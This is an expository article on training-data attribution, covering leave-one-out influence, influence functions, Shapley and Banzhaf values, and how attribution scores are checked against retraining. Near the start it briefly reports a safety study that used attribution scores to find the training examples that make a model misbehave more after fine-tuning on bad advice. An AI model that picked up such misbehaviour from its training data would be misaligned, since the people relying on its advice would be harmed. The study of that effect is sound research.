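# Leave-one-out influences and Shapley values as ground truth for training-data attribution

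## What attribution scores claim and why they are hard to check

Training-data attribution traces a trained model's behaviour back to the examples it learned from. An attribution method gives each training example a score for its contribution to one chosen behaviour, such as the label an image classifier picks or a fact a language model recites. Developers use the scores to find mislabelled data and to decide which examples to keep. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also describes proposals to pay data owners in proportion to these scores. Much of the current work builds on a 2017 paper by Koh and Liang that applied influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, to deep learning.

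Safety researchers also use attribution scores. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used them to find the examples that make a model misbehave more after training on bad advice. Training on high-scoring examples led to more misbehaviour than training on low-scoring ones. The researchers found no clear sign that models from the same family agree on which examples matter most. They could not rule out that this was due to a quirk in how the scores were computed, because measuring the true effect of any single example would have required retraining with a lot of compute.

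### The table of scores

The setting has four ingredients. A training set S holds n examples, z₁ to zₙ. A learning algorithm turns S into a model with parameters θ(S). A query is the test input or output under study. The measurement f is one number read off the model for that query, for instance its loss (a penalty that grows as the model gives the right answer less probability) or a logit (a raw output, before conversion to a probability). Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, define an attribution method as a function that takes a query and a training set and returns n real numbers, one per training example. Several queries give a table with a row for each query and a column for each example. Here is a toy version with invented scores:

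| Query and answer | "Obama was born in Hawaii" | "Obama was born in Honolulu" | "Honolulu has fine beaches" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama's birth state: Hawaii | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Obama's birth city: Honolulu | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Real tables of attribution scores are very large. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) scored 365 million passages of web text against some 5,400 factual queries, or about two trillion cells.

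Size makes attribution scores hard to check, but the greater obstacle is that people can't determine them by inspection. A person can look at a photograph and say that it shows a cat, and enough such labels make a test set for a classifier. Looking at the training data isn't enough to fill in a cell of the table above. The 0.5 is a claim about the model that the same algorithm would have produced from different data, and nobody trained that model. The Obama example comes from *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022). A model that says he was born in Hawaii may have read exactly that, or may have inferred it from a sentence about Honolulu, and a person can't tell which by reading the two sentences.

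Finding training text that resembles a model's answer is easier than measuring influence, but resemblance doesn't show that the text caused the answer. OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), a public tool, searches 4.6 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text and shows within seconds where phrases of a model's answer occur word for word. Its developers warn users against reading these matches as causes of the answer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead finds matches by their similarity in the model's own internal encoding, and it also makes no claim that they influenced the answer.

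Chang and colleagues found that the text that most resembles a query is not always the text that most influences the model's answer. They compared TrackStar, a gradient-based attribution method, with BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by shared keywords, on a language model with 8 billion parameters. BM25 was much better at finding sentences that state the queried fact. Its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when a correct sentence always comes first, was 0.592, against 0.365 for TrackStar. But TrackStar did better when Chang and colleagues took one further training step on a retrieved sentence and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. Sentences chosen by TrackStar raised that probability by 0.90% on average, compared with 0.41% for BM25 and 0.52% for sentences already labelled as stating the fact.

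A step taken after training may be a poor guide to what happened during it, since a sentence that taught the model a fact early on may have nothing left to teach. Park and colleagues ran a test that avoids this problem. They fine-tuned a smaller language model on a set of factual passages, removed those that a given method ranked highest, and trained again. According to a survey by Deng and colleagues, removing the passages ranked highest by TRAK, the gradient-based method under test, had a larger effect than removing BM25's choices or the passages that state the facts, which are the ones a human annotator would have marked as the right answer.

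The influential passages can look odd. When a model correctly predicted that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, TrackStar's top passage was the biography of a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned little about the man and predicted the city from the association between names and nationalities. That is plausible, but one could come up with a similar explanation for almost any passage. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) warn that a high score may come from some other feature that the example and the query share. They trained models with and without the sentences that carry a given fact or grammatical construction, so that they knew where the behaviour came from. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, though they did not always contain the fact or construction itself.

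### Target quantity, reference value and estimate

If inspection cannot show what the right scores are, someone has to define them and then compute them. Park and colleagues describe the usual approach, which treats a method's scores as estimates of some "ground-truth parameters". The phrase covers two things. The first is the target quantity, or estimand, which is a precisely defined number that the scores are supposed to estimate. The usual candidates are the leave-one-out influence, which is the effect of retraining without one example, and the Shapley value, which averages an example's effect over training subsets of every size. The second is the reference value, which is the number an evaluator actually obtains with a finite amount of computation. The method's own score, the estimate, is a third number and normally takes much less computation to get.

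An attribution score can mislead because its target is not the quantity of interest or because it estimates that target inaccurately. For example, an investigator who wants to know why a model gives dangerous advice, but measures its loss on one particular sentence, has changed the question before computing anything. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call it a specification mismatch when two methods aim at different quantities, and reserve "approximation error" for a method that misses the quantity it aims at. Rege (2026) likewise holds in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* that researchers must say what they are approximating before asking how accurate the approximation is.

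The reference value may also be inaccurate, even when the target is right. Training involves random choices, so two runs on identical data give different measurements, and an average over a few runs is still somewhat noisy. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) concludes that closer agreement with such references does not guarantee that a method will retrieve better examples. Finally, the estimate itself relies on shortcuts that reduce computation. Together, these shortcuts can make it unclear what a method is estimating. Deng and colleagues write in their survey that, after the changes that let influence functions run on large models, it is unclear whether the result still approximates leave-one-out or tracks something else.

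A low correlation between scores and references can therefore come from any of the three, and the correlation alone does not tell which.

### How methods produce their scores

The most direct methods train many models on random subsets of the data and infer each example's contribution from how the measurement differs between models trained with and without it. Estimators of the Shapley value work this way, and so do datamodels, which fit a linear formula that predicts the measurement from which examples were included. According to Park and colleagues, an accurate datamodel may need tens or hundreds of thousands of trained models.

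Unrolled differentiation needs far fewer training runs. It treats the whole training run as one long calculation and differentiates through it to find how the final measurement depends on each example's weight. The MAGIC algorithm does this exactly, while SOURCE divides the run into a few segments and approximates within each.

Influence functions use only the finished model. They combine two gradients (the directions in which moving the parameters changes a quantity fastest) with the curvature of the loss to estimate the effect of slightly reweighting an example. The effect of having example zᵢ in the training set is roughly −(1/n) ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(zᵢ), where ∇f is the gradient of the measurement, ∇L(zᵢ) is the gradient of the example's loss, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. For a large network, H is far too big to invert, and methods such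 as EK-FAC and TrackStar differ mainly in what they use instead.

TracIn, the best-known gradient-product method, does not use the Hessian. It multiplies the query's gradient by the training example's gradient at several checkpoints saved during training and adds up the products.

Representation similarity takes the least compute of the attribution scores. It compares the vectors by which the model internally encodes the query and the example, without simulating any training. Li and colleagues show that such a score still equals the exact effect of one artificial training step on a linear output layer with everything beneath it frozen, though that may not be an effect anyone wants to know.

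These methods do not agree closely enough for one to validate another. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 of them on seven fine-tuned language models and five tasks. Agreement was moderate among methods that use the same kind of information, such as gradients or word overlap, and low among methods that use different kinds. When two methods estimate the same target but rank the examples differently, Li and colleagues note, at least one must be wrong, but the comparison does not show which.

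### The standard evaluation

Evaluators usually check attribution scores by comparing them with reference values. They pick some queries and training examples, compute a reference value for each pair by retraining, compute the method's score for the same pairs, and correlate the two sets of numbers.

For example, *LoRIF* (2026), which presents an attribution method designed to scale to large models, used 1,024 sequences of Wikipedia text as the training set and 487 further blocks as queries. It drew 50 of the training sequences at random before computing any scores, so that the test would not cover only examples the method had already ranked highly. For each of 50 seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices, it trained one GPT-2 model on the full training set and 50 more, each with a different one of the sampled sequences left out, for a total of 2,550 training runs. Within each seed,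 all 51 models started from the same parameters and used the same data order and batches, which removes some of the noise from the comparison. Covering all 1,024 sequences this way would have taken 51,250 runs, even for this small training set.

The researchers correlated the 50 scores with the 50 reference values for each query, then averaged the correlations over the 487 queries. The size of the effects can differ between queries, and a pooled correlation would partly reflect those differences. Other evaluators use the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which involves removing many examples at once and comparing summed scores with the results.

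Three measures of correlation are in common use, all running from −1 to 1. Pearson's works on the numbers themselves and reaches 1 when they lie on a rising straight line. Spearman's is Pearson's formula applied to ranks. Kendall's takes every pair of examples and subtracts the share that the two lists order differently from the share they order alike. Suppose four examples have these reference values and two methods score them:

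| Training example | Reference value | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Pearson | | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Spearman | | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Kendall | | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Each method swaps one neighbouring pair, so the rank measures give both methods the same score, while Pearson's correlation gives them different scores. Method 1 swaps C and D, whose effects are nearly equal, but method 2 fails to put the one example with a large effect first. Method 2's mistake is worse for someone looking for the main cause of a behaviour. However, a single extreme value can dominate Pearson's correlation.

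The survey by Deng and colleagues reports the objection that Spearman correlation ignores scale and can hide large errors in magnitude. Switching to Pearson correlation only partly helps, since it also stays the same when every score is multiplied by a thousand, so neither correlation tests whether a score of 0.5 means a change of 0.5.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *dattri*, a software library for attribution, define leave-one-out correlation with Pearson's measure, whereas the LDS uses Spearman's and Li and colleagues use Kendall's. Figures from different measures are not directly comparable, as the 0.80 and 0.67 in the table show, but the choice of measure often does not change how methods rank. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, another such library, tested four methods on 50 queries against 400 retrained models. MAGIC ranked first on both measures (0.983 by Spearman's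 and 0.979 by Pearson's), followed by SOURCE (0.387 and 0.431), EK-FAC (0.257 and 0.295) and TrackStar (0.184 and 0.206).

### Which way the sign points

The literature has no single sign convention, and mixing up signs would turn a perfect correlation of 1 into −1. Park and colleagues subtract the measurement without the example from the measurement with it. The survey's leave-one-out formula subtracts in the opposite order, as does the definition of Li and colleagues when the intervention is a removal. Sindlinger and colleagues note in a footnote that their influence formula has the opposite sign from that of Koh and Liang, who asked what happens when an example gains weight.

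From here on, influence means the measurement with the example in the training set minus the measurement without it, and we convert results from papers that use the opposite sign. If the measurement is a logit or the log-probability of an answer, a positive influence means the example supported the answer. If it is a loss, a positive influence means the example made the model worse on the query.

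## The leave-one-out target

The leave-one-out influence of a training example zᵢ compares the model trained on the full set S with one retrained on S∖{zᵢ}, the same set without zᵢ:

influence of zᵢ = f(θ(S)) − f(θ(S∖{zᵢ}))

In the toy table above, the entry for the Honolulu sentence and the birth-state query would be the log-probability of "Hawaii" after training on all three sentences minus its log-probability after training on only the other two.

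The leave-one-out target is appealing largely because it is a causal effect that anyone with the data and the training code can, in principle, measure by experiment. The experiment doesn't depend on a theory of how the model learns, so researchers can use it to test methods that have little else in common. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, call predicting the effect of a removal the "idealized" objective of attribution.

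### From deleted observations to influence functions

The idea comes from regression analysis. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed deleting each observation in turn, refitting the model and measuring how far the coefficients move relative to their confidence region. One of his examples relates employment to six economic variables from 1947 to 1962. The year that fitted worst, 1956, had little effect on the coefficients. Removing 1951 moved them furthest, to the edge of the 35% confidence region, although a search for outliers would not have found that year. Cook remarked that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War.

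The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows that a single fit of a linear regression is enough to compute every set of leave-one-out coefficients exactly, without running a new regression for each deleted observation.

A related idea from robust statistics is to change an observation's weight slightly instead of deleting it. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied essentially the first derivative of an estimator, the rate at which an estimate changes as one value gains a little weight. Cook and Weisberg (1980), in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, applied influence functions to regression and warned that a few unusual cases can shape a fitted model more than the overall relationships in the data do. Machine-learning papers usually cite their book, *Residuals and Influence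 in Regression* (1982), for the formula.

These datasets were tiny by later standards, with 24 observations in the 1980 paper. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) found ways to compute the formula for models with thousands of parameters and tens of thousands of training examples.

### Deriving the formula

The derivation assumes the loss has second derivatives and is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount and so has exactly one minimum. It also assumes that training finds that minimum.

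Let R(θ) = (1/n) Σⱼ L(zⱼ, θ) be the average training loss. Now give example zᵢ some extra weight ε, and let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimise

R(θ) + ε L(zᵢ, θ).

At ε = 0 this is the ordinary fitted model. At ε = −1/n the extra term cancels the example's own share of R, which leaves the leave-one-out model. (The other terms are still divided by n and not by n − 1, but a constant factor does not move the minimum.)

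At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every ε

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(zᵢ, θ(ε)) = 0.

Since the left side stays at zero as ε varies, its derivative with respect to ε is also zero:

[∇²R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇²L(zᵢ, θ(ε))] · dθ/dε + ∇L(zᵢ, θ(ε)) = 0.

Setting ε = 0 removes the second term in the brackets and leaves H, the Hessian of the average loss. Strong convexity guarantees that H has an inverse, so

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ).

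Up to this point everything is exact. The approximation is to follow this slope in a straight line over the whole distance from ε = −1/n, where the example is absent, to ε = 0, where it is present. The parameters then change by about −(1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ). Treating the measurement as a straight line too, and applying the chain rule, gives the formula stated earlier:

influence of zᵢ ≈ −(1/n) ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(zᵢ).

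When f is the loss on zᵢ itself, the formula gives a value that is zero or negative. This sign is correct because training on an example lowers the model's loss on it.

### A worked example with four numbers

Suppose the training data are the values 1, 2, 3 and 10, the model is a single number θ, and the loss on a value z is (z − θ)². The best fit is the mean, 4. Without the 10 it is 2, so the exact influence of the 10 on the mean is 2.

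The measurement is θ itself, so ∇f = 1. The second derivative of the loss is 2 for every value, so H = 2. The gradient of the loss on the value 10 is −2 × (10 − 4) = −12. The formula therefore gives an estimate of −(1/4) × 1 × (1/2) × (−12) = 1.5, a quarter less than the true effect.

The shortfall arises because the influence function uses the slope at full weight for the whole distance, although the slope changes along the way. If the 10 has weight w and the other values keep weight 1, the mean is (6 + 10w)/(3 + w). Its slope is 1.5 at w = 1 but rises to about 2.67 as w falls to zero, because the total weight shrinks and the mean moves further from 10.

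In linear regression the error has an exact form, which Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, set out:

exact influence = influence-function estimate / (1 − h).

Here h is the example's leverage, xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ, where xᵢ holds the example's inputs and X stacks the inputs of all the examples. Leverage measures how much an example's prediction changes per unit change in its own observed value. Fitting a mean to four numbers is a regression in which every input is 1, so XᵀX = 4 and h = 1/4. If the 10 were an 11, the mean would rise by 1/4. Dividing 1.5 by 1 − h = 3/4 gives the true value, 2.

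*Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) derives the same factor by replacing the Hessian of the full data with that of the remaining examples. In the example, this changes the Hessian from H = 2 to (1/4) × 3 × 2 = 1.5, and the formula then gives exactly 2. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) gives a similar correction for a broader class of fitted models, with a small error that shrinks as the dataset grows.

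A second error appears when the measurement is nonlinear. If f is the squared error on the 10, it equals (10 − 4)² = 36 with the 10 in the data and (10 − 2)² = 64 without it, so the true influence is −28. The influence function gives −18. Correcting for leverage brings the estimate to −24, and the remaining error of 4 comes from approximating f with a straight line.

These errors need not show up in a correlation:

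| Value removed | Mean without it | Exact influence | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | −1.00 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 4.67 | −0.67 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 4.33 | −0.33 | −0.25 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 |

All four values have the same leverage, so every estimate is too small by the same fraction, a quarter, and the correlation is still 1. In most regressions the leverages differ, and then the ranking can be wrong too. Hu and colleagues constructed a dataset in which the influence function ranks one point first, but removing a different point, the one with the highest leverage, changes the prediction most. They warn that estimates can correlate well with the true effects overall and still be misleading about extreme examples, which investigators are often looking for.

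### Koh and Liang's comparison with retraining

Koh and Liang first tested their estimates on a logistic regression classifier with 7,840 parameters, trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. They picked a test image that the model got wrong, took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on its loss, and retrained without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely, and an approximation to the inverse Hessian that needed less computation did nearly as well.

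They also tried a model outside the theory's assumptions, a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters trained on a tenth of MNIST. It had not converged after 500,000 steps, and its Hessian was not positive definite, so they added a small constant to its diagonal (damping) before inverting it. For the 100 training images with the largest estimated influence, the predicted and actual changes had a Pearson correlation of 0.86.

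The result encouraged others to use influence functions on neural networks, and the comparison became a standard metric called leave-one-out correlation. But the test was easy in two ways. Koh and Liang compared only the images that their method had ranked highest, where the effects are large. For the network, they also deleted an image and continued training from the finished parameters for 30,000 steps instead of retraining from scratch, which keeps the new model close to the old one, as the formula assumes.

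### One retraining per example

Getting reference values for every training example takes much more compute. Outside linear regression there is no exact shortcut, so the model must be retrained once for each one.

For their *dattri* library, Deng and colleagues sampled 5,000 MNIST images and trained 5,000 leave-one-out models for a logistic regression classifier and another 5,000 for a three-layer network with about 110,000 parameters. They published the models so that other researchers would not have to repeat the work. Doing the same for the web passages that Chang and colleagues scored would require 365 million more pretraining runs.

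Deng and colleagues used these models to test nine attribution algorithms. They reported the correlations as charts and gave each algorithm a coarse grade. On logistic regression, all nine did better than random scores. Three of the four versions of influence functions got the top grade, as did TRAK, though TRAK had to be averaged over 10 or more trained models to match them. On the network, all nine got the grade "similar to random".

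The poor results on neural networks may be due more to the leave-one-out reference than to the algorithms. In the same benchmark, TRAK did much better than random on networks when the test was to predict the results of training on random halves of the data. The leave-one-out test used only one retrained model per removal, so it could not average out the effect of random choices in training. The network also used dropout, which adds randomness by switching off some units at each step. Deng and colleagues themselves regard leave-one-out as less informative for models whose loss is not convex.

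### Low agreement in deep networks

The best-known evidence against influence functions raises the same difficulty. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated Koh and Liang's comparison on a range of networks. The first was trained on the Iris dataset of flower measurements and was small enough for them to compute the Hessian exactly. The Spearman correlation between estimates and retraining was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.508 without it. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

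For larger image classifiers they chose two test images per network, one with the highest loss and one with a median loss. For each they retrained without each of the 40 training images that had the most estimated influence, again continuing from the finished parameters. The table gives some of the Pearson correlations for networks trained with weight decay, from the smallest network to the deepest:

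| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.95 | 0.92 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| ResNet18 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| ResNet50 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.24 |

Agreement tends to fall with depth, but it also depends heavily on the test image. For LeNet on MNIST, agreement looks good on one image and poor on the other. Weight decay does not always help, since VGG13 on CIFAR-10 reached 0.79 without it on the image with the highest loss. With only two images per network, any single figure is weak evidence.

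Basu and colleagues also found that Koh and Liang's choice of examples affected the agreement. On a small network like Koh and Liang's, agreement was good for the training images with the highest estimated influence but much worse for those at the 30th percentile.

The most telling experiment used ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images. The correlations for both test images were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues questioned whether removing a single training image could noticeably change the model. When they continued training for two more epochs (passes through the data) with nothing removed, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. A change of that size could easily hide the effect of one missing image, so even a perfect attribution method would have scored badly against this reference.

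Later researchers developed this point. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the procedures used to validate the estimates. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2023 paper traced part of the apparent fragility to the design of the evaluation, and that other work attributed much of the leave-one-out error to randomness in training. Another reply, *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), argues that in deep networks the formula tracks a different quantity from the effect of retraining.

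Some of the low agreement that earlier studies found was probably due to crude influence estimates, and some to poor references. Hong and colleagues found that more accurate approximations of the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in the LDS on a convolutional network, where the common EK-FAC approximation scored 0.25 and a more accurate calculation averaged over several trained models reached 0.6. For large models, Basu and colleagues suggested removing groups of examples, because a group's effect is easier to detect.

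### What the target assumes

Even a perfectly measured leave-one-out influence has a narrow meaning. Using it involves assuming that each dataset leads to one definite model, that the training recipe stays fixed, that removal is the change of interest, and that all the other data stay the same. Whether these assumptions are reasonable depends on what the influence is used for.

With a strongly convex loss, each dataset determines one model, but a neural network can end up with different parameters each time it is trained. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines attribution in terms of the expected measurement, averaged over the random choices in training. An average suits a developer who is debugging and will retrain anyway. It also seems fair for crediting data owners, since nobody should earn less because of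 a random seed. It is less suitable for explaining one deployed model, because an example may have mattered a great deal in the run that produced that model and hardly at all on average.

Keeping the recipe fixed means using the same learning rate, number of epochs and sequence of training stages. This is natural for a deployed model, because its recipe is already on record. It is usually acceptable for debugging too, unless the developer retunes the settings after cleaning the data. It is more awkward for deciding what to pay data owners, because a model can partly forget what it learned in an early stage, as Bae and colleagues point out. The same text may therefore earn its owner less if the developer used it early.

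Removal is close to what happens when a data owner withdraws their data. A developer who finds a wrong label would often rather correct it than delete the example. Koh and Liang also derived a formula for this case, in which the example's weight moves to the corrected version. When the aim is to explain a deployed model, nobody intends to change anything, and removal is one hypothetical among several.

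The assumption that all other data stay the same can fail. In reinforcement learning, a model acts and then learns from the results, so removing one experience changes what it does next and therefore what data it collects. Rege argues that the target should include this change. *RL-IF* (2026) tests the idea on FrozenLake, a simple game, with 256 retraining runs in which later data could change after a removal. Scores that allowed for the change had a mean correlation of 0.687 with the measured effects, compared with 0.538 for TracIn. The standard error on TracIn's figure was 0.165, so the advantage is far from certain.

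With a fixed dataset, the assumption works well for debugging when only a few examples cause the error. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict hospital readmission after removing all but four of the young children from the data. Three of those four had been readmitted, and the model made mistakes on many other children. For one such mistake, the four children's estimated influences were 30 to 40 times as large as those of the next most influential patients. If there had been hundreds of similar children, removing any one would probably have changed little, and the cause would have been harder to find.

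Leave-one-out's assumption that everyone else's data is already in place is hardest to defend when crediting data owners. Two owners who supply the same text may each get a score near zero, even if removing both copies would make the model much worse.

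## The Shapley target and how it differs from leave-one-out

The Shapley value gives duplicated data some credit, because it counts what an example adds to smaller training sets as well as to the full one. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1951 for cooperative games, in which players together earn an amount that depends on who takes part and then divide it. With training data, the players are the examples, or larger units such as all the data from one owner.

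A utility function v corresponds to the earnings and gives every subset T of the training data a number v(T). Usually v(T) is the validation accuracy of a model trained on T alone, but it can also be the measurement for a single query. The marginal contribution of example zᵢ to T is v(T ∪ {zᵢ}) − v(T), the change in utility when zᵢ is added.

### Two ways to read the formula

For n training examples, the Shapley value of zᵢ is

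φᵢ = Σ [k! (n − 1 − k)! / n!] · [v(T ∪ {zᵢ}) − v(T)].

The sum runs over every subset T that lacks zᵢ, including the empty one, and k is the number of examples in T.

In *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) explain the formula by imagining that the data arrive in a random order. Each example is credited with whatever it adds to the examples already there, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all n! orders. The weight in the formula comes from counting the orders in which exactly the members of T precede zᵢ. The k members of T can be arranged in k! ways, and the n − 1 − k examples after zᵢ in (n − 1 − k)! ways.

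The same formula is an average over subset sizes. In a random order, zᵢ is equally likely to take any position, so the number of examples ahead of it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n − 1. The Shapley value is therefore the average of zᵢ's marginal contribution over all subsets of each size, averaged again over the n sizes with equal weight. With ten examples, the one subset that holds all nine others counts as much as the 126 subsets of four combined. The contribution to that largest subset is the leave-one-out influence, which has a weight of one tenth in the Shapley value here.

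### Three sources in two worlds

*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example that shows how the two targets differ. Three sources supply training data, and the validation set consists of equal parts of three kinds of data, A, B and C. In world one, each source holds a different kind. In world two, sources 1 and 2 both hold the same data of kinds A and B, and source 3 holds C. A model makes correct predictions on the kinds of data it has trained on.

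| Training data | Utility in world one | Utility in world two |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Source 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Source 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Source 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Sources 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Sources 1 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Sources 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

In world one every source adds 1/3 to any subset, so its Shapley value and its leave-one-out influence are both 1/3.

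In world two, source 1 adds 2/3 if it arrives before source 2 and nothing if it arrives after. It arrives before source 2 in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3. Averaging by subset size gives the same result. Source 1 adds 2/3 to the empty set, an average of 1/3 to one other source (nothing to source 2, 2/3 to source 3), and nothing to the other two together. The mean of these three numbers is 1/3. The same calculation gives source 2 a value of 1/3. Source 3 always adds 1/3, so its value is also 1/3.

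We can compute the leave-one-out influences in world two from just the last four rows of the table. Removing only source 1 or only source 2 leaves the utility at 1, while removing only source 3 lowers it to 2/3.

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, world one | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Leave-one-out, world one | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Shapley value, world two | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
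| Leave-one-out, world two | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

Under leave-one-out, sources 1 and 2 get no credit because each is a perfect substitute for the other, which leaves two thirds of the model's performance uncredited. Shapley splits that credit between them. The split looks much more reasonable for paying the owners, but leave-one-out is more informative for deciding what to drop, since it correctly shows that either source can be removed (though not both). The Shapley values are identical in the two worlds, so they don't reveal that world two has a spare source. Wang and colleagues generalise this into a theorem that Shapley values alone cannot determine which of two subsets is better to train on.

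### The four axioms

Shapley's argument for his formula was that it is the only one to satisfy a short list of conditions. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, give the list in its usual modern form, with four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values of all the examples add up to the utility of the full training set. If a model with no training data already has some utility, they add up to the gain over that.
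- Symmetry: two examples that make the same difference to every subset of the others get the same value. Exact copies therefore get equal credit, whoever supplied them.
- Null player: an example that never changes the utility of any subset gets zero.
- Linearity: if one utility function is a weighted sum of two others, the values are the same weighted sum. An example's value for accuracy on a whole test set is then the average of its values for the individual test items.

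Shapley himself needed only three, because his version of efficiency also covered players who add nothing, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*.

The proof of uniqueness uses every axiom. It starts with a utility function that equals 1 if the training data include every member of some group G, and 0 otherwise. Examples outside G are null players and get zero. The members of G are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal values, and by efficiency each gets 1 divided by the size of G. All other utility functions are weighted sums of these simple ones, with one term for each possible group, so linearity determines their values too.

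In world two the weights are 2/3 for source 1 alone, 2/3 for source 2 alone, 1/3 for source 3 alone and −2/3 for the pair of sources 1 and 2. All other groups have weight zero. The negative weight is the overlap between the two copies. Sources 1 and 2 share it equally, so each has a Shapley value of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

It matters little that the axioms cover every conceivable utility function while a developer has only one training set and one way of scoring models. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proved that it is enough to apply the axioms to games built by adding and subtracting subgames of the one at hand. A subgame is the same game played with only some of the players.

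### From dividing profits to valuing data

Two groups applied the Shapley value to training data in 2019, both with payment for data in mind. Jia and colleagues were building a data market with a large US hospital, in which patients submit medical records and analysts pay to train models on them. They needed a rule for sharing that money among the patients, and chose the Shapley value because no other rule has all of its properties.

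Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, named the approach Data Shapley and also used it to judge data quality. They trained a different model on each of three datasets with some wrong labels, then inspected the examples in order of value, lowest first. They found the wrong labels sooner when they ranked examples by Shapley value than by leave-one-out. On two of the three models, the leave-one-out ranking was about as good as a random order.

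In another experiment, the players were 22 British health centres whose patients' data trained a predictor of colon cancer. The Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value, and Ghorbani and Zou suspected its patients were unusual. Age was the best single predictor in the whole population, but in Nottingham the ages of diagnosed and healthy patients did not differ significantly.

Supporters of the Shapley value argue that the uniqueness theorem settles which target is right. Anyone who accepts the four axioms must also accept the Shapley value, and no experiment could overturn the theorem. This argument is strong when there is a fixed sum to divide, as in the hospital's data market.

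Ghorbani and Zou, however, claimed more than the theorem supports. They list three conditions, omitting efficiency, and state that leave-one-out fails them and that only the Shapley value, up to a constant factor, meets them. Leave-one-out meets all three. An example that never changes the utility has zero influence, interchangeable examples have equal influences, and an example's influence on the sum of two utilities is the sum of its influences on each. Leave-one-out violates only the efficiency axiom, so the axiomatic case for preferring the Shapley value depends on efficiency.

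### The semivalue family

Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1981), in *Value theory without efficiency*, characterised the class of semivalues, which satisfy the other three Shapley axioms but need not satisfy efficiency. Their theorem, as Kwon and Zou (2021) restate it for data in *Beta Shapley*, is that every semivalue is a weighted average of marginal contributions in which the weights depend only on the size of the subset. The class includes leave-one-out, which puts all the weight on the largest subset, and the Shapley value, which gives each size the same weight.

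Semivalues also include the Banzhaf value, which Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, proposed for training data. It gives every subset the same weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. Subset sizes therefore get very unequal total weights, because far more subsets are of middling size than are very small or very large. With 1,000 examples, about 95% of the Banzhaf weight falls on subsets containing roughly 470 to 530 of the other examples. Wang and Jia chose the Banzhaf value because its ranking of examples can withstand larger errors in the utility than any other semivalue's ranking can.

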